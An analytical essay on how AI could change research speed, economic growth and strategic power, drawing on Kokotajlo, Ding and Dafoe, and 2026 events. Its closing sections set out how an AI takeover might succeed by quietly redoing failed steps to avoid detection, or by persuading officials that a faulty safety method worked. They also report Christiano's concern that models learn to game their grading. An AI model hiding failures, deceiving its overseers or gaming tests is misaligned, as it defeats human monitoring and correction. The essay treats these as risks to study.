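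Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and that automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast. If METR is right that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, the automated share there would already be somewhat above 40%. Takeoff, measured from when AI could do 20% of AI research, would then have begun, even though national productivity figures still show no clear effect. OpenAI's figures also support this, but they show that much work is left to automate, since its agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

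Testing can make AI's errors matter less in research, but only if each test takes little computing time. Suppose a laboratory can test ten million small changes to a program in a day, and 1% of the changes AI suggests work. The failures waste little computing time, and no team of people could suggest that many changes. Now suppose each test means training a model, and the laboratory can run only 1,000 tests a month. If 5% of its researchers' ideas work and 1% of the AI's do, testing only the researchers' ideas produces 50 improvements a month, while testing only the AI's produces 10. Checking uses up limited computing time here instead of an expert's hours, so the AI's unreliability again limits its value.

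Computing power is hard to increase quickly because AI chips depend on a very complex supply chain. Davidson adds that research is hard to divide among many workers, since some steps have to follow others, and that AI still can't do some tasks. Some experiments are slow however clever the researcher is, so a new model that needs four months of training and testing will take at least that long even if AI designs it instantly.

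Choosing which experiments to run may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI, and neither OpenAI's practice nor METR's tests of evaluation design show that AI is ready to do it. AI may still learn to, since Barak saw no sign in late 2025 that a need for new experiments was slowing models' progress. But the evidence so far better supports AI speeding up research under human direction than AI doing research on its own.

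Korinek and colleagues find that, in all three scenarios, AI's contribution to research in general raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas take decades to pay off in full. They say this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation. More than one economist who reviewed the work told Anthropic that it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

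Faster AI research would shorten the wait for reliable models proportionally much more than the wait for firms to use them. If errors in the worked example fell a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, AI would reach 99.9% reliability after one year instead of two. The last firm would finish rebuilding in the seventh year instead of the eighth, or sooner if the better AI could also do the rebuilding.

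## Could AI matter strategically before it transforms the economy?

If firms take years to rebuild around AI, AI could shift the balance of power while national output still looks ordinary. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued in December 2020 that this was a serious possibility. He thought forecasters should care less about growth than about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expected people to lose this influence gradually.

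### Why the danger might come before the growth

Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from better AI, each after some delay from the capabilities that cause it. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that similar capabilities cause both and that the delays are about equal. Kokotajlo saw little reason to believe either claim.

The delays might differ partly because of cost. In one of his scenarios, an AI as able as a person costs $10,000 an hour to run. Using it to replace a million office workers for 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 trillion, more than half of America's GDP, so nobody would do it. Running one copy day and night would cost about $88 million a year, which a government could easily afford if the AI's advice helped win a war.

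Growth also requires new products, factories and customers, while political and military events can move faster. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo added that a hostile AI would not need an army, because it might only have to persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked and then wait. People could also cause damage themselves, for example if rival superpowers kept their best AI off the market or if persuasion tools ruined public debate.

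Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, which doubles it in 500 years. At that rate, world population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while rough estimates put the actual increase nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, but he still held that the outcome was settled by 1700.

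Paul Christiano was not persuaded either. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because companies would develop AI products so quickly that each generation could boost the economy before a much better one arrived. Adoption has since been slower than that. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people still did only about 1.4% of work with AI in mid-2026.

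Another objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that growth speeds up only when machines take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then they could probably do at least one of the dangerous ones. This is plausible but depends on which tasks those are. He also stressed that growth could still come first.

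### What electricity did to armies and navies

The history of electricity suggests a much slower change in military power. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly, indirectly and late. Electricity gave navies searchlights, radio and guns that a central controller could fire together. It also raised factory output, which helped Britain go from 154 military aircraft in 1914 to building 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War. But some of the most important uses, such as radar, came only in the 1940s.

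People were bad at predicting these effects. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Organisations also resisted the new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains saw messages from shore as a threat to their authority.

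Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, a narrower technology that needed far less from the rest of the economy. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Russia came close to matching Britain in submarines but not in electrical communications, because it had few electrical engineers and depended on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

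Ding and Dafoe think that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its most important military effects may not come until around the 2050s. They caution that adoption may be getting faster and that AI differs from electricity in other ways, such as its ability to act on its own.

Their dates also give some support to Kokotajlo, because they show that a broad technology can have narrow uses that matter early. Tannenberg took place five years before American factories began their productivity surge. In 1917 British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, a German diplomatic message whose publication helped bring the United States into the war. Military electrification as a whole took until the Second World War, but interception and codebreaking influenced the First, before most American factories had gained much from electric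 motors.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding developed the slow view into a theory of how countries rise. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy, even if another country invented it. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely in the United States. Ding attributes such differences largely to how many ordinary engineers a country trains.

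On this theory, a few months' lead in AI matters little. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to win the race to spread AI, and that its leaders worry too much about inventions leaking to China. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China has already chosen to compete on adoption, with cheap models that anyone can download and run. In *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas.

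*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of the book with a reply from Ding. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides the present, because nobody can know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. That would undermine Ding's timetable, but it depends on drop-in AI workers, which firms do not yet have.

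Ding's cases are about economic strength over decades, but a sudden military advantage could matter sooner. A three-month lead in office software gains a country almost nothing, while learning to read a rival's secret messages three months early may gain it a great deal. If it also warns its own institutions first, they get a head start on defence.

### One success or thousands in a row

Whether AI can matter early depends partly on how reliable it must be at a task. A search for a proof or a software flaw needs only one success (pass@k), while a hospital or a payment system needs success nearly every time (pass^k). The table compares a search that succeeds on one try in 1,000 with a payment system that fails on one payment in 1,000, assuming each attempt is independent.

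| Number of tries or payments | Chance the search succeeds at least once | Chance the payment system makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A search tool that is right only once in 1,000 tries has about a 95% chance of finding an answer within 3,000 tries. A payment system that fails at that same rate has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 payments. To have a 95% chance of making all 3,000 without error, it could fail only about once in 58,000 payments.

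Retrying gives the largest advantage when checking is quick, failures do little harm and the AI doesn't fail the same way every time. In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, only some results are quick to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptographer, says that a complete break is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest improvement on an existing attack is much harder to check. Lean can help, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the researchers meant.

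### Cryptography and model restrictions in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

A more serious announcement followed on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026)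 links the findings to a National Security Agency warning three days earlier, which urged a faster move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

AI changed the security plans of at least one major government while economists were still arguing over whether it had affected productivity. This is strong evidence that AI can have strategic effects before broad economic ones. But the change is far from a point of no return, and only a small group can judge the size of the effect because the companies are withholding their methods. A mathematical weakness also has to become a practical attack before it gives anyone an advantage.

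Defending against such a discovery is slow because it requires complementary investment, which also slowed the electrification of factories and delays AI's economic gains. A single attack can threaten everyone who uses an algorithm, but each organisation has to find and replace that algorithm in its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital with old equipment and few engineers will probably take longer.

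Software security poses a similar problem. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a defender has to close every flaw that matters. In June, intelligence agencies jointly warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months", as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell both AI and security, so their warning also serves their interests. Defenders can reduce the attacker's advantage by running the same searches on their own software first and fixing what they find.

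Governments had begun to act on such concerns by mid-year. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary scheme. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and at first it gave only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

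These restrictions show what officials feared, but they do not prove that the models were dangerous. They also show how strategic importance can slow economic change, because a firm can't redesign its work around a model it may lose next month. Nineteen days of restrictions was too short to affect national productivity, but lasting restrictions would resemble a mild version of Kokotajlo's scenario, in which governments keep the best AI off the market.

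### How reliable would military AI have to be?

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change intelligence, communications, logistics and planning more than weapons. Military uses need very different levels of reliability. Suppose a navy has 100,000 satellite photographs, ten of which show a ship it is looking for. An AI flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 1,000 photographs. At five minutes per photograph, analysts could check the flagged ones in 84 hours, while checking the whole set would take more than 8,300 hours. If a weapon with the same error rate fired at everything it flagged, it would hit about 1,000 wrong targets and nine right ones.

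Armed forces can use unreliable AI early for search, as long as people check what it finds. Logistics needs more reliability, as a hospital does, because a supply system has to deliver the right parts every day. It also has to connect with old systems and routines, so the US Navy's fifteen years with radio seem a better guide there.

Militaries face more deliberate attempts to make their AI fail than most firms do, and an enemy may need to find a weakness only once. In the Second World War, by one estimate, Allied jamming and other countermeasures made Germany's radar-directed anti-aircraft guns 70 to 75% less effective. An average success rate from peacetime tests could therefore badly overstate how well an autonomous weapon would do in battle. But a commander who expects to lose may accept a higher failure rate than any hospital would.

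### Would a takeover need flawless steps?

An Arachne Mag essay dismisses the greatest strategic risk, an AI takeover of the world, on the grounds that an AI that can't do ordinary office work dependably could not carry out the thousands or millions of precise, high-stakes actions required. Simple arithmetic seems to support this, since an AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake.

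That calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the plan. If the AI can notice and quietly redo a failed step, it only needs to get a step right the first time when failure would expose it or do lasting damage to the plan. Its chance of success is 98% with 20 such steps and 37% with 1,000. Nobody knows how many a takeover would involve, though Kokotajlo's scenario of persuading officials to trust a faulty safety method might involve few. Close monitoring helps because it makes mistakes harder to hide, so more steps have to go right the first time.

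Needing only one success is also less of an advantage here than in mathematics. A failed proof does no harm and the search can continue, but a failed takeover attempt may alert people, who can shut the system down. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and people stopped the AI after the first, the risk would be 1%. If nobody noticed or responded to the failures and the AI could make a hundred independent attempts, the risk would be about 63%.

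Christiano's recent view is much more alarming than Arachne Mag's. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Better reliability would not fix this, because a model that games its tests consistently is more reliable than one that does so at random, but also more dangerous. Christiano's warning is hard to reconcile with his earlier expectation that growth would speed up before the point of no return, unless growth is about to rise very soon.

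In its October *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

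Arachne Mag and METR could both be right about today's models. But an AI's limitations offer less protection as it improves, and on software tasks the 80% time horizon has reached a given length about a year after the 50% horizon. Errors therefore delay both the economic gains and the takeover risk. Slow reorganisation mainly delays the gains, because an AI that could deceive its developers would not need hospitals and law firms to redesign their work first. If reorganisation is the longer delay, the dangerous period could begin years before AI's dependability is visible in economic growth.

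### Would economic data give a warning?

Under these conditions, ordinary growth would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become seriously dangerous within three years, and that productivity figures would look ordinary today in 90% of the cases where it does and 98% of the cases where it doesn't. Seeing ordinary figures should then lower the estimate only to about 19%. The figures would be a better warning if AI had to be in use throughout the economy before it became dangerous, as Christiano's 2020 view implied.

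Growth can also stay ordinary for reasons largely unrelated to AI's abilities. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a later forum post, mentions the argument that governments will block AI-driven innovation in fields like housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist without making everyone rich.

Kokotajlo agreed with a suggestion that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than GDP, since investors look ahead. But share prices reflect expected profits, and an AI that a government kept for itself might earn none. He preferred to judge takeoff by whether, before a point of no return, smaller failures would give warning and many groups would have advanced AI, and by how varied the systems would be, how worried people would be, and how strange the world would have become.

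The events of 2026 look fairly encouraging in some of these respects. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that advanced capability was not confined to one group. Governments responded before anyone reported serious harm. The warning came from the developers' own tests, months or years before any effect could have appeared in national accounts. However, the public learned of the findings only after the companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.
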